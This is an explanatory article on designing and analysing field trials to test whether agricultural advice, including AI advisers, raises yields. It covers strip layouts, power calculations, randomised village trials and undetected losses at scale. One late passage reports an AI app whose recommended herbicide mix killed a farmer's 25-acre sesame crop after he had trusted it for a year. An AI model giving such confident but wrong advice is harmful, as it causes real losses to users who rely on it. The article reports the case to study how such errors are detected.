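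The researchers began with null trials, in which nitrogen had no effect. A sound analysis should give false positives in 5% of these. Treating pixels as independent produced false positives in 32% to 40% of them, depending on the layout. When the model accounted for which strip each pixel came from, the rate fell to about 4% in randomised trials with long strips. Averaging each strip to a single number worked equally well.

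The same problem occurs with real yield maps. Tanaka (2021), in *Assessment of Design and Analysis Frameworks for On-Farm Experimentation*, drew imaginary treatments on maps of three Japanese wheat fields. Several of these treatments appeared to have significant effects under ordinary regression, which assumes independent errors, although none had any effect. Repeating the treatments more often across the field was not enough to prevent these false positives.

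Some researchers defend trials with a single treated strip because many farmers won't manage anything more complicated. *Proposed Method for Statistical Analysis of On-Farm Single Strip Treatment Trials* (2021) describes such trials on six fields in New York, each with one strip of extra nitrogen between two ordinary strips. The researchers used earlier yield maps to allow for good and bad ground, and found that treating readings as independent understated the uncertainty here too. Past maps help, but with only one treated strip, a new wet patch or a blocked drain can look exactly like a treatment effect, and no calculation can separate them.

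### How many strips, and how long

After finding which analyses were valid, Cao and colleagues compared layouts by the smallest gain each could detect with 80% power. The gain is the extra yield from applying 120 kg of nitrogen rather than none, as a percentage of average yield.

In a common commercial layout, with four replicates of strips about 500 metres long, a plain comparison of strip averages within blocks could detect a gain as small as 8.4%. A second analysis of the same averages could detect a gain of 4.9%, because it also estimated how closely neighbouring strips resemble each other and used this to remove more of the soil's effect. A farmer using the plain comparison would need eight replicates to detect a gain that small.

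The table gives results for the more precise analysis, with the treatments in random order.

| Strips per treatment | Total length per treatment | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 800 m | 2.4 km | 6.4% |
| 12 of 200 m | 2.4 km | 2.4% |
| 4 of 500 m | 2.0 km | 4.9% |
| 10 of 200 m | 2.0 km | 2.7% |
| 8 of 500 m | 4.0 km | 2.2% |
| 4 of 1,100 m | 4.4 km | 2.9% |

For the same area of land, more and shorter strips could detect a smaller gain than fewer and longer ones in all 66 comparisons. Doubling the number of replicates cut the smallest detectable gain to between 49% and 66% of its previous value, while doubling the length cut it only to between about 73% and 85%. Each extra metre of strip lies next to land that the combine has already measured, so it adds little new information. Mercer and Hall had found the same thing with scattered mangold plots 115 years earlier.

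In a field 800 metres long, full-length strips are the easiest to manage, and the extra length still helps. The finding matters when the farmer has to choose between length and replicates. In a short field, the farmer can lay two sets of strips end to end. In the simulation, this reduced the smallest detectable gain by roughly a fifth on about the same land, provided the order was random.

Strips can also be too short for the combine's yield monitor to measure accurately. Grain takes about 13 seconds to travel from the cutting head to the sensor, and grain from different places mixes on the way. Iowa State University Extension's *Best Management Practice for Spatial Layout of Field Trials* reports a test in which some plots received 150 pounds per acre more nitrogen than their neighbours, enough to make a clear difference to the maize. The yield monitor did not detect the difference in plots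 shorter than 100 feet (30 metres), and measured it consistently only in plots at least 200 feet (60 metres) long.

Missing data change which analysis is best. Combines lose readings when they turn or clog, and analysts delete faulty ones. When Cao and colleagues removed 10% to 40% of the data from each strip, the strip averages no longer covered the same stretches of land. An analysis of individual pixels that included which strip each came from could then detect gains about half the size of those the best analysis of averages could detect. Pixel data are therefore useful, as long as the analysis doesn't count each pixel as a replicate.

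All these percentages come from a simulated field with no headlands or abrupt changes of soil. Its yield rose in a straight line with nitrogen, whereas real yields level off. The researchers repeated the main comparisons on fields with other patterns of variation, and adding replicates still worked better than adding length every time, but they have not yet applied their recommendations to real strip trials. An operator can therefore rely on the ranking of layouts more than on the 4.9%, which could easily be 10% on a patchier farm.

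### Random or systematic order

Farmers often prefer a systematic order, such as low, medium, high, repeated across the field, because it is easier to drive. In the simulation, it was also slightly more precise for averages of long strips. But it made most of the tests unreliable. On long strips, the analysis of pixels with a term for the strip gave false positives in 12.6% of null trials with a systematic order and 4.5% with a random one. When two sets of strips were laid end to end, the rate with a systematic order was 17.2%. Only the analysis that allowed for similarity between neighbouring strips remained reliable.

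A systematic order is better for mapping where nitrogen pays. It keeps every spot in the field a short, predictable distance from a strip of each rate, while a random order can leave some spots far from one of the rates. In the Curtin simulation, the best maps had errors about a fifth smaller under a systematic order. *Optimal design for on-farm strip trials* (Cao, Grose and colleagues, 2022), an earlier simulation study from the same university, found this advantage when yield followed a curve but no significant difference when it followed a straight line.

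The disagreement is almost as old as randomisation. William Gosset, who published as "Student", defended systematic layouts against Fisher until his death in 1937. He argued that their added precision was worth more than a theoretically valid estimate of error. In *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Speed (1990) sides with Gosset on the particular strip method that Gosset and Fisher argued over.

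A random order is the safer choice for testing whether an AI adviser's recommendations beat current practice, because the operator has a stake in the result and randomizing loses little precision. An operator who wants to train the adviser to vary the rate within fields has a good reason to use a systematic layout instead.

A fixed order also does less harm when there are many farms. The soil may favour the left-hand strip on one farm and the right-hand strip on the next, so the errors tend to cancel, and any remaining error shows up as variation between farms' results. This fails if every farmer makes the same choice, such as putting the new treatment away from the shaded edge of the field.

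New machinery allows other layouts. The Western Producer's *Prairie on-farm research programs refine strip-trial methods to deliver clearer results* describes a Canadian project in which the machine gradually raises and lowers the rate along a single pass. This gives a curve of yield against rate, much as a response trial does. For a yes-or-no decision such as spraying a fungicide, the machine switches the treatment on and off along the strip.

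### From one field to many

One field gives only one site-year, however well the farmer lays out the strips, so the operator has to repeat the comparison elsewhere. The number of site-years needed is approximately:

n = 7.84(s² + e²/r) / d²

- **n** is the number of site-years.
- **d** is the true average difference that the trial should be able to detect.
- **e** is the standard deviation of the difference between two paired strips that comes from soil and other chance causes.
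- **r** is the number of pairs at each site.
- **s** is the standard deviation of the true effect between site-years, since the same advice may help more on one farm than another.
- **7.84** is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the usual 5% false positive rate and 80% power.

Suppose the operator wants to detect a 3% yield difference, about 0.37 tonnes per hectare of maize. Paired strips differ by 8%, as in the invented field above, and the true effect varies by 4% between site-years. With four pairs at each site, the bracket is 16 + 64/4 = 32. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 9 gives 27.9, so the trial needs 28 site-years.

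| Pairs per site | Site-years needed | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 42 | 84 |
| 4 | 28 | 112 |
| 8 | 21 | 168 |
| Unlimited | 14 | |

Doubling the pairs from four to eight saves seven site-years but adds 56 pairs. No number of pairs brings the requirement below 14 site-years, because extra pairs shrink only the e²/r term. (The formula is slightly optimistic for small trials, and adding two site-years to each figure corrects this.)

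If recruiting and visiting a farm costs C and each pair of strips costs c, the total cost is lowest when r, the number of pairs per farm, is (e/s) × √(C/c). In this example e/s is 2, so if a new farm costs as much as four pairs, four pairs per farm is best. More pairs per farm make sense when farmers are hard to recruit, because that raises C.

These invented figures are close to what a real network found. *A Framework for Visualization and Analysis of Agronomic Field Trials* (Laurent, Kyveryga and colleagues, 2019) analysed strip trials by Iowa farmers. A fungicide raised soybean yields by an average of 4.5% in 206 trials over nine years, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 5.1%. Planting soybeans in narrower rows raised yields by an average of 1.4% in 18 trials, with an interval from a 2.1% loss to a 4.6% gain. These intervals imply standard deviations between trials of about 4.4% for the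 fungicide and 7.3% for row spacing, compared with 5.7% in the invented example with four pairs per site. To detect a 3% difference, an operator would need about 17 site-years if the effects of the advice varied as little as the fungicide's, and about 46 if they varied as much as those of row spacing.

### Why one good season proves little

The formula assumes that site-years are independent, but farms in one region have the same summer weather. Mercer and Hall had warned that phosphate pays better in wet seasons, so even a perfectly accurate one-year trial gives a value that holds only for that year. Speed considers this a fair criticism of Fisher too. The differences between plots that Fisher worked to control are often far smaller than those between years and places.

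The Iowa row-spacing trials show how testing in only one kind of weather can mislead. Laurent and colleagues found signs that narrow rows lost their advantage when more than about 15 cm of rain fell in July, probably because damp, crowded plants catch more disease. A network that ran all its trials in one dry summer could have recommended narrow rows to everyone. An earlier Iowa study found a gain of 5.6% over three years at five locations and recommended narrow rows.

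Suppose, in the 3% example, that half of the variance in the true effect comes from weather that every farm shares. If the operator runs all 28 site-years in one summer, the real standard error is about 3.0%, not the planned 1.1%. The usual calculation would give only 0.9%, because it relies on differences between farms, and the shared weather moves every farm's result in the same direction. This is the same pseudo-replication as treating pixels in one strip as independent, because the farms all share one season. If the advice made no difference on average over the years, the operator would still find a significant effect more than half of the time.

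Even with unlimited farms, the operator would then need seven seasons to reach 80% power. Few AI developers will wait that long. They can shorten the wait by choosing regions with different weather in the same year, and by recording rainfall and soil at each site to learn when the advice works. They can also score the adviser on archived trials from past seasons, which cover weather that has not recurred since.

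Small trials also produce misleading successes. One field with four pairs has only about 8% power to detect a 3% difference when strips are as noisy as in the example. Suppose an operator tests 100 new versions of an adviser, each in one such field, and 20 of them change yield by 3% while the other 80 have no effect. One or two of the real changes will reach significance, along with about four of the versions that have no effect. Most of the significant results would therefore be false, although Licht describes a p-value of 0.05 as 95% confidence that the treatment caused the difference. With 80% power, the operator would detect 16 of the real changes, along with the same four false ones.

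### Reading a null result

An agronomist with the on-farm network of Manitoba Pulse and Soybean Growers told The Western Producer that farm trials find no significant difference about 80% of the time. Farmers in the network value these results, and some have saved money by sowing fewer soybean seeds. When a farmer is deciding whether to stop buying an input, such as a nitrogen-fixing product, finding no benefit is as useful as finding one.

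But Licht goes too far in writing that a non-significant result shows the treatments made no difference. Only 112 of the 206 Iowa fungicide trials showed a significant gain on their own. Many of the farmers who ran the other 94 could have concluded that the fungicide didn't work, even though the average gain across the network was clear.

An operator who knows how large a loss would matter can use the confidence interval to judge whether a trial was large enough to settle the question. At the earlier prices of $1 per kg for nitrogen and $0.16 per kg for grain, cutting the rate from 190 to 150 kg saves $40 per hectare, the value of 250 kg of grain. The farmer loses money only if yield falls by more than 0.25 tonnes per hectare, or about 2%. The four invented blocks gave an interval from −1.9 to +1.3 tonnes, which extends to both sides of −0.25, so they can't show whether the cut would lose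 money. If the whole interval lay above −0.25 tonnes, the farmer could cut the rate with some confidence, whether or not the yield difference was statistically significant.

Ruling out a small loss takes a large trial. Suppose the two rates really yield the same. With 28 site-years, the interval would extend about 2.2% either side of the estimate, so the trial could usually rule out a loss of 5% but not one of 2%. The operator would need 63 site-years to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2% loss. At the five English wheat sites, a machine-learning plan and the agronomists' practice gave similar yields. But if those sites varied as much as the ones in the example, the trial could reliably have detected only differences of 7% or more.

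### What to decide before sowing

People who choose how to judge a trial after seeing the harvest can nearly always find something in its favour. If an operator tests four unrelated outcomes, such as yield, protein, profit and nitrate, each at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Testing zones within a field separately also raises the risk. When Cao and colleagues tested ten zones separately in null trials, 38% of trials had a false positive in at least one zone. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of zones brought this back to around 5%.

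The operator should therefore write down the following before anyone sows, and give a dated copy to someone outside the company:

1. **The main outcome.** For nitrogen advice this could be profit per hectare at stated prices, with nitrate loss reported separately.
2. **The smallest difference that matters.** This sets the number of site-years, and later decides whether a null result is reassuring or merely inconclusive. Choosing it after harvest makes it easy to call any loss too small to matter.
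3. **The analysis.** It should name the strip as the unit, keep the blocks and say how it will combine farms and seasons.
4. **The rules for leaving out data.** In the row-spacing trials, the field with the largest gain had been hit by hail in July, and plants in narrow rows may have recovered better. There are reasonable arguments for keeping such a field and for dropping it, but the choice shouldn't depend on which side it helps.
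5. **The end date.** Checking the results every season and stopping at the first significant one raises the false positive rate. With five equally spaced checks it reaches about 14%.

An AI adviser's developers may replace the underlying model several times before the trial ends. The operator can keep the old version running for the trial farms, or at least save the exact recommendation for each field and the version that produced it. If the budget allows, adding strips at a few other rates can keep the results useful for evaluating later versions. If a later version recommends 120 kg, researchers can't evaluate that advice from strips at only 150 and 190 kg, but they probably can with five rates.

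## Randomising the advice across farms and seasons

A strip trial can show whether 150 kg of nitrogen works better than 190 kg on a field, but it can't show whether having an adviser helps farmers. In a strip trial, someone makes sure that each strip gets the planned rate. A farmer who gets advice over the phone may mishear the rate, apply half of it because fertiliser is expensive, or ignore the advice. Roughly half of the Kenyan FarmerChat users whom 60 Decibels interviewed gave accounts consistent with having followed the advice. If following the advice raises yield by 6% and half of the farmers follow it, offering it raises the average yield by only 3%.

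Farmers also follow some advice more readily than other advice. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that in tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya, trust rose when the advice fitted farmers' own experience and the messages they already received. An adviser may therefore have many followers partly because it tells them to do what they would have done anyway.

Comparing farmers who followed the advice with farmers who didn't brings back confounding, since the followers may have more money or better land. An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this by offering the adviser to farmers chosen at random, then comparing everyone who got the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Dividing the difference by the share of offered farmers who followed the advice gives the effect on the followers, provided that the offer changed nothing for the others and nobody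 in the control group got the advice. For example, if the difference is 3% and half of the offered farmers followed the advice, the effect on the followers is 6%.

### What could produce a 50% gain

iSDA's *Virtual Agronomist* (2025) reports that the non-profit's WhatsApp adviser raised yields by about 50% in the first season "compared to traditional practices". The World Bank puts the increase at 1.6 times. Neither describes a control group. The comparison could be with the same farms a year earlier, with neighbouring farms or with a regional average, and each has its own bias.

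In a hypothetical case, the service compares its users' yields with the regional average from the previous year. Better rain has raised everyone's yields by 20%, and the people who signed up were already getting 25% more than the regional average. Their yields would be 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times the old average even if the advice had done nothing.

Some of the reported gain is probably real. But *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of seven digital farming programmes in Asia and Africa that found an average yield gain of 4%. Fertiliser plans for individual plots may well raise yields more than general messages do, but a claimed gain 12 times as large needs to be tested against a control group. iSDA planned to enter Senegal, Nigeria and Ghana in 2025, and could have created a control group at little extra cost by opening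 the service first in randomly chosen districts.

### Setting up the trial

Randomising the advice by individual farmer gets the most information from each farm, because neighbours share soil, rain and dealers, and comparing them removes those influences. But control farmers can hear the advice from their neighbours. In the Indian state of Odisha, where Cole and colleagues worked, most farmers named other farmers and input dealers as their main sources of information. If control farmers picked up a third of a 3% gain this way, the trial would measure a gain of only 2% and would need 2.25 times as many farms to detect it.

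A cluster-randomised trial avoids most of this spillover by assigning whole villages or districts to treatment or control, and leaving a gap between treated and control villages reduces it further. When the advice passes through an intermediary, the trial can randomise intermediaries instead. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot, running until January 2027, that randomises by agripreneur, a local entrepreneur who serves farmers.

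The control group should have whatever advice farmers would get without the service. That advice usually comes from dealers and the occasional extension agent, and now sometimes from a general chatbot. An operator can promise the control villages access later and draw lots for the order in which they join. This is fairer to them, but the comparison ends once they have joined.

During the trial, the operator should record which advice farmers in both groups received and ask what they did with it. Some control farmers will find the service themselves. If 10% of them follow its advice, compared with 50% of the treated farmers, the measured gain falls from 3% to 2.4%.

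The operator has to measure the harvest the same way in both groups, preferably with interviewers who don't know which villages received the advice. Farmers who have had months of free help may report a better crop out of politeness. A crop cut, which involves weighing the grain from a small marked area, is more reliable than asking farmers but costs more. The operator should also try to reach farmers who stopped using the service, because leaving out the disappointed ones would exaggerate the benefit.

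The trial has to run through at least one harvest, and longer if the advice could cause harm that builds up slowly. A two-year trial would miss most of the damage from depleting a soil's phosphorus.

### How many villages it takes

If the farms are independent, the number needed in each arm is approximately:

n = 2 × 7.84 × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of yields between farms, d is the effect to detect, and 7.84 again comes from a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. If s is 25% and d is 3%, n is about 1,090 farms per arm.

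Yields on farms in the same village are correlated, because a single storm or a bad batch of seed can affect them all. The correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in yield that lies between villages. With m farms in each village, the number of farms must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 farms per village and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each arm needs about 3,160 farms in 158 villages.

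| Farms per village | Villages per arm | Farms per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 305 | 1,525 |
| 20 | 158 | 3,160 |
| 50 | 129 | 6,450 |
| Unlimited | 109 | |

Surveying 50 farms per village instead of 20 doubles the number of interviews but reduces the number of villages needed by only 29 per arm. Low take-up affects that number more. If only a quarter of the farmers followed the advice instead of half, the average gain would fall to 1.5%, and the trial would need four times as many villages, about 630 per arm.

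A figure of 25% is also optimistic for smallholders. Before the Odisha trial began, the first group of farmers reported rice yields with a standard deviation of 62% of the mean, though some of that variation was probably error in memory or measurement. With that much variation, detecting a 3% gain takes about 6,700 independent farms per arm. Profit varied even more, with a standard deviation more than twice its mean, so detecting even a 10% rise would take about 7,000 farms per arm. Knowing each farm's earlier yields reduces these numbers, but only to the extent that past yields predict later ones.

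Randomising individual farmers within villages avoids the factor of 2.9, since differences between villages cancel out. With the same number of farms, it would have more statistical power than randomising villages unless control farmers picked up more than about 40% of the gain. But the estimate would still be too low by the share they picked up.

### What the Odisha trial found

Cole and colleagues tested Ama Krushi, a free phone service that sends rice farmers weekly recorded advice. Farmers can also record questions for agronomists to answer. Government agronomists review the messages and adapt them to the farmer's location, type of land and sowing method, and the service doesn't use generative AI. When many callers report the same pest, the service sends advice to everyone in the area.

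The state had kept five districts out of the general rollout. The researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers there and offered the service to a random half, randomising by household rather than by village. Of these, 5,204 joined the study before the main season of 2021, and the researchers surveyed them after that harvest and the next. The other 8,471 joined in time for the 2022 season, and the researchers estimated their yields only from satellite images.

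Nearly everyone who received the offer registered. In the first season, 94% listened to at least some of the advice, and in the second 84% did. But the average farmer answered only 55% of the calls in the first season and spent about 28 minutes on the service in total. Only 4% submitted a question.

Even with this light use, farmers with the service knew more about the recommended practices and used slightly more of them. Over the two seasons, their reported yield was 1.7% higher and their total harvest 4.1% higher. The harvest gain was more certain and remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Profit in 2021 rose by about 4%, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of roughly 19% to a rise of 28%. In 2022, 21% of control farmers lost more than half of their rice, and the service made such a loss about 10% less likely.

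Total harvest rose more than yield partly because some farmers planted more land. Among farmers who started with low yields, the extra land could explain about 60% of the extra rice. A strip trial would not have shown this, because it fixes the planted area in advance.

The benefits depended heavily on the weather:

| Season and area | Effect of the service |
|---|---|
| 2021, excess rain during growth | Harvest 9.4% higher; yield 6.8% higher, but less certain |
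| 2021, cyclone at harvest | Smaller gains, not statistically significant |
| 2022, too little rain | Severe crop loss 21% less likely |
| 2022, sudden river flooding | Close to zero |
| Areas without a major shock | No significant effect |

This pattern has plausible explanations. After heavy rain, the service told farmers when to reapply fertiliser and watch for pests, but no message could save a field once a river had flooded it. However, the researchers identified the shocks after the fact and had not designed the trial to measure effects by type of weather. Most of these estimates became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

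The satellite estimates supported the survey in the first year but not the second, showing a small yield gain in 2021 and none in 2022. They came from a model that the researchers trained on 1,247 crop cuts and applied to every farmer's main rice plot. The model's typical error was large, at 1,194 kg per hectare against an average yield of 3,227 kg. Farmers' own reports agreed with the satellite estimates when the researchers divided the harvest by the plot size measured before the trial, but not when they divided it by the area farmers said they had planted. Changes in the planted area may explain the difference, but the second-year yield gain remains in doubt.

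The satellite data were more useful for checking the survey. About 20% of farmers answered neither follow-up, which could have biased the results if farmers the service hadn't helped were more likely to drop out. But satellite estimates of yield did not predict who would drop out in either group.

Two of the four authors worked for the non-profit that built the service, and a third sat on its board. They registered their main analyses before collecting the follow-up data, which limited their freedom to pick favourable ones. Treated and control farmers lived near each other, so spillover could have made the service look less effective than it was.

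### Why more farms can't replace more seasons

Recruiting more farmers in 2021 could not have shown the researchers what the service does in a drought. The average benefit from that season would also have been misleading, because excess rain hit areas with 21% of Ama Krushi's users, compared with 6% in a typical year. In those areas, the service raised profit by an estimated $30 per farmer, although this figure did not remain significant after correction. If that were the only benefit, the average user would have gained $6.30 in 2021 but would gain only $1.80 in a typical year.

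The service would still be good value. It cost $0.76 per farmer in 2021 and about $0.20 once it had over 5 million users, and Cole and colleagues estimate long-run benefits of about ten times the cost. A more expensive service with the same effects could look worthwhile in 2021 and lose money in most other years.

The same problem affects the trial with 158 villages per arm. Suppose the advice raises yield by 3% on average over many years, but the effect varies between seasons with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A one-season trial then estimates the long-run effect with a standard error of about 2.3 points. Doubling the villages in that season reduces the standard error only to 2.1 points, while repeating the original trial in a second season, with new villages, reduces it to 1.6. Spreading the villages across regions with different weather also helps, as it does for strip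 trials.

### The generative-AI trials under way

Researchers have registered large trials of generative-AI advisers in three African countries. All three are still running and none has posted results.

| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Farmer.Chat | FarmerChat | A chatbot on Telegram |
| Planned size | 600 villages, 3,000 observations | 317 kebeles, about 2,600 households | 240 villages, 1,680 households |
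| Comparison group | No help installing the app | No introduction to the app | The chatbot without information about risk |
| End date | March 2027 | January 2028 | December 2027 |

In the Kenyan trial, which Abate and colleagues (2025) registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, researchers help farmers in half of the villages install Farmer.Chat and show them how to ask it questions. Farmers in half of the villages with the app and half of those without also watch a video of a local farmer, meant to raise their aspirations. This creates four groups of 150 villages, so the researchers can test the app and the video separately and see whether they work better together.

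Singh and colleagues found that users liked Farmer.Chat, but this earlier evidence came largely from interviews, focus groups and usability tests with over 300 people. The new trial covers two growing seasons, but its main outcomes are use of advice, knowledge, farming practices and confidence in making decisions. Productivity and income are secondary outcomes. With five households per village, yields varying by 25% and a within-village correlation of 0.1, the trial could detect a 3% yield gain in one season. The smallest detectable gain would be about 7.5% if yields varied as much as in Odisha.

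The Ethiopian trial tests two ways of delivering the advice in kebeles, the country's smallest administrative units. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes a control group, a group whose extension agents learn to use FarmerChat, and a group whose agents also sign up farmers. Comparing the last two will show whether giving farmers the app adds anything beyond giving it to their agents.

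This trial can detect a change in annual farm revenue only if it is at least 21% of the average. That is about five times the average yield gain in the earlier digital programmes, so finding no significant effect on revenue would be weak evidence that the advice doesn't work. Detecting a 3% change would take about 49 times as many kebeles. The trial is better suited to measuring changes in practices, though its registration may overstate how small a change it can detect. The registration equates 0.17 standard deviations of fertiliser use with 3.5 percentage points, but when 45% of households use fertiliser, 0.17 standard deviations is about 8.5 points.

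In *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026) are testing what an AI chatbot should tell maize farmers in Nigeria about fertiliser. Every group gets a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than none. The control version recommends a rate and gives a single figure for the expected return. The other three groups also learn how much the return could vary with weather and prices. One of these watches a short video about risk, and another plays an investment game that encourages farmers to ask the chatbot about their chances of making a profit.

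### One season against Nebraska's farmers

Published results on how a generative-AI adviser affected a harvest come from a much smaller test. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln runs a farm management contest called Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS), in which teams decide how to grow maize and university staff carry out the decisions. A research group gave ChatGPT-4o data on the soil, the weather and past performance, and entered the contest with its decisions. According to the university's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026), the yield from ChatGPT-4o's decisions ranked in the top third and was significantly higher than the average of the farmers' plots.

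The AI entry used irrigation water less efficiently than average, possibly because the model lacked data on irrigation costs, and it was not among the most profitable entries. The researchers attribute the weaker profit partly to simple decisions about when to sell the grain, which the AI did not make. They also occasionally adjusted the AI's recommendations, so the entry tested the model together with a team of experts.

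TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report* shows why a high yield doesn't guarantee a profit. In the 2024 contest for sprinkler-irrigated maize, the competing team with the fourth-highest yield used more nitrogen and water than any other and lost $47 per acre (about $116 per hectare). Each team had three plots, placed at random in three blocks of one field, so the contest covers only a single site-year. Only 2.1 bushels per acre, less than 1% of the yield, separated the fifth-placed team from the eighth.

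The contest shows that a general chatbot could guide a maize crop through a whole season, with some supervision, without a serious failure. The chatbot's effect on the yield is unknown because the same researchers didn't also grow a crop without it. Comparing the entry with the average farmer mixes the chatbot's contribution with that of the experts who supplied its data and checked its advice.

A better contest would give the AI to half of the teams at random. Yields in 2024 had a standard deviation of about 8% between teams, so a contest with 30 teams could reliably detect only differences of about 8% or more. Detecting a 3% difference would take about 100 teams in each group, and if they all competed in the same year, the result would still apply to only one season.

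### When the model changes before the results arrive

The university published its account of the GPT-4o entry in April 2026. By then Nipuna Chamara, who led the entry, had competed again with newer tools. Farms.com's *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026) reports that Chamara's team came seventh for yield in 2024 and first in a contest at Mead, Nebraska, in 2025. The newer system could look up live weather and market data and use results from past contests.

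The improvement may be real, but the two results don't measure it, because the second contest took place on a different field in a different season, and the team had another year of experience. TAPS's *2025 Sprinkler Irrigated Corn Farm Management Competition-ENREEC* planned for about 30 teams, and one of them would have come first even if none had improved. Separating the effect of a new version from the effect of the weather requires the old and new versions to advise farms in the same season.

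Some of a trial's findings will still be useful after the model is replaced, such as how many farmers act on advice, how much yields vary within and between villages, and how far advice spreads to neighbours. These depend more on the farmers than on the model, though a clearer or more persuasive model could change how many farmers follow its advice. These findings help the operator plan the next trial.

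Evidence about the old version's effect on yields applies to the new version to the extent that both give the same advice. The operator can compare their advice by giving the new version the farmers' saved questions and the data the old version had. Suppose the old version raised yields by 3% and the new one gives equivalent advice to 90% of farms. Even if its advice to the other 10% reduced their yields by ten percentage points compared with the old advice, the average gain would fall only to 2%. But those farms could still suffer serious losses, so agronomists should review the changed recommendations, and the operator can test the disputed ones in strips.

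A trial can also test a kind of advice instead of one version of a chatbot. If the Nigerian farmers make better decisions when they know how much their returns could vary, that finding could apply to later chatbots too. It would be less useful if the effect depended on how well this chatbot explained risk. Running the same comparison with two different models would help show whether the effect depends on the chatbot.

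Another option is to test the rule for updating the adviser. Before the trial, the operator writes down the tests a new version must pass to replace the old one, and the treated villages then receive whichever version is current. For example, a new version might have to lose no more profit than its predecessor on archived response trials and give no dangerous answers to a set of 3,000 questions. The trial then measures the effect of a service updated under this rule. The Odisha trial was similar in that agronomists updated Ama Krushi's messages throughout, so its results describe the service over two seasons rather than a fixed set of messages.

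This design averages results across versions, so a good version can mask a bad one. When a new version arrives, the operator can randomly choose some treated villages to keep the old version for another season, unless the old version has proved dangerous. This comparison is fair but may lack statistical power. If the new version raises yields by one percentage point more than the old one, detecting the difference takes nine times as many villages as detecting a 3% gain, or more than 1,400 per arm.

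Randomised comparisons of versions of the advice therefore tend to use outcomes that can be measured sooner. Precision Development, the non-profit that built Ama Krushi, sent coffee farmers weekly calls over several months to test advice written by its AI system. Preliminary results showed that farmers listened to at least as much of the AI-generated advice as of the advice it was compared with, but only a comparison of harvests could show whether it helped them grow more coffee.

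## How bad advice goes undetected at scale

In 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu in Chuzhou, China, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in a sesame crop. Wu had distrusted the app at first but came to trust it after a year of useful answers. Wu sprayed the mixture of herbicides and insecticides it recommended, and by the next day the seedlings on about 25 acres (10 hectares) were dying, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*. One of the herbicides, probably fomesafen (the translated name is garbled), is meant to kill broadleaf weeds in soybean, and sesame is a broadleaf plant. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* adds that the app displayed a warning to verify its answers.

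Wu noticed this error because it was fast, total and visible. Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, and it named the right herbicide, so the operator had a record of the failure almost at once. The year of good experience is harder to interpret, because some of the earlier advice could have reduced Wu's yield by a few per cent without anyone knowing.

### A loss that no single farm can detect

Suppose an adviser's recommendations reduce yield by 3% and save nothing on inputs, and each farm's yields vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 15%. A farmer who compares seasons before and after adopting the advice needs 2 × 7.84 × (15/3)², or about 390 seasons on each side, to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. With one season on each side, the harvest under the bad advice would be larger 44% of the time.

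If farmers follow this advice on a million hectares that would otherwise yield 10 tonnes each, they lose 300,000 tonnes of grain a year. At the price used earlier, $0.16 per kg, the lost grain is worth $48 million, or $48 per hectare.

An operator with records from every farm can average out hail and patchy soil, but not the weather that the farms share. If the regional average yield varied by 8% from year to year, detecting a 3% loss by comparing yields before and after the advice would still take about 110 seasons on each side. On the assumptions used earlier, a randomised comparison could detect a 3% difference in a single season with about 160 villages per arm. The comparisons that farmers and operators usually make would not detect it.

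### What hides the loss

When only half the farmers in a district use an adviser, the other half provide a rough, confounded comparison. Once nearly everyone follows the advice, there are hardly any fields left to show what would have happened without it. The few farmers who still do something else probably differ in other ways too.

The same gap appears in the marketing of nitrogen-fixing products, which contain bacteria that are supposed to replace some of the fertiliser. Sellers often compare a farmer's normal nitrogen rate with a reduced rate plus the product. Daniel Kaiser, a Minnesota soil specialist quoted in Jenkins's *Do N-Fixing Biological Products Work?*, points out that this comparison leaves out the reduced rate without the product. On the invented yield curve from earlier, a farmer who cut nitrogen from 225 to 180 kg per hectare and added a useless product would harvest 28 kg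 more grain. The farmer could credit the bacteria with replacing 45 kg of nitrogen that the crop didn't need.

Farmers can also blame the weather for a poor result, and they are often partly right. Rules that recommend the same nitrogen rate every year lead to too much being applied in dry years and too little in wet ones, according to Science Societies. In a wet year, the farmer sees yellow leaves and blames the rain, which did wash nitrogen away, but an adviser that accounted for the rain might have recommended a top-up in time. In a dry year, the farmer sees no sign of the surplus nitrogen.

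Sellers can blame the weather too. When Jenkins asked the seed and chemical company Corteva about university trials that found no benefit from its nitrogen-fixing product, it replied that the studies needed more data to account for uncontrolled variables like weather and pests. That is a reasonable objection to relying on one trial, but treated and untreated plots in the same trial have the same weather, so a bad season can't by itself explain why they yield the same.

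Some harm from bad advice never reaches the farmer who followed it. Nitrate from Midwestern fields contributes to the summer "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico, where there is too little oxygen for marine life. Science Societies reports that even at the economically optimum nitrogen rate, a substantial amount leaches from some soils, especially sandy ones. An adviser that recommended 50 kg per hectare too much on a million hectares would add 50,000 tonnes of surplus nitrogen a year. The people who drink the affected water or fish in it don't use the adviser, so their complaints never reach its operator. They also can't tell which farms the nitrate came from.

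Dissatisfied users drop out of the data. Suppose the adviser lowers yields by 3%, and the fifth of farmers with the worst harvests, whatever the cause, stop using it. With yields varying by 15%, the remaining users' harvests would average about 2% above normal, and the operator's records would show a gain. The Odisha researchers guarded against this by following up with farmers who had stopped listening.

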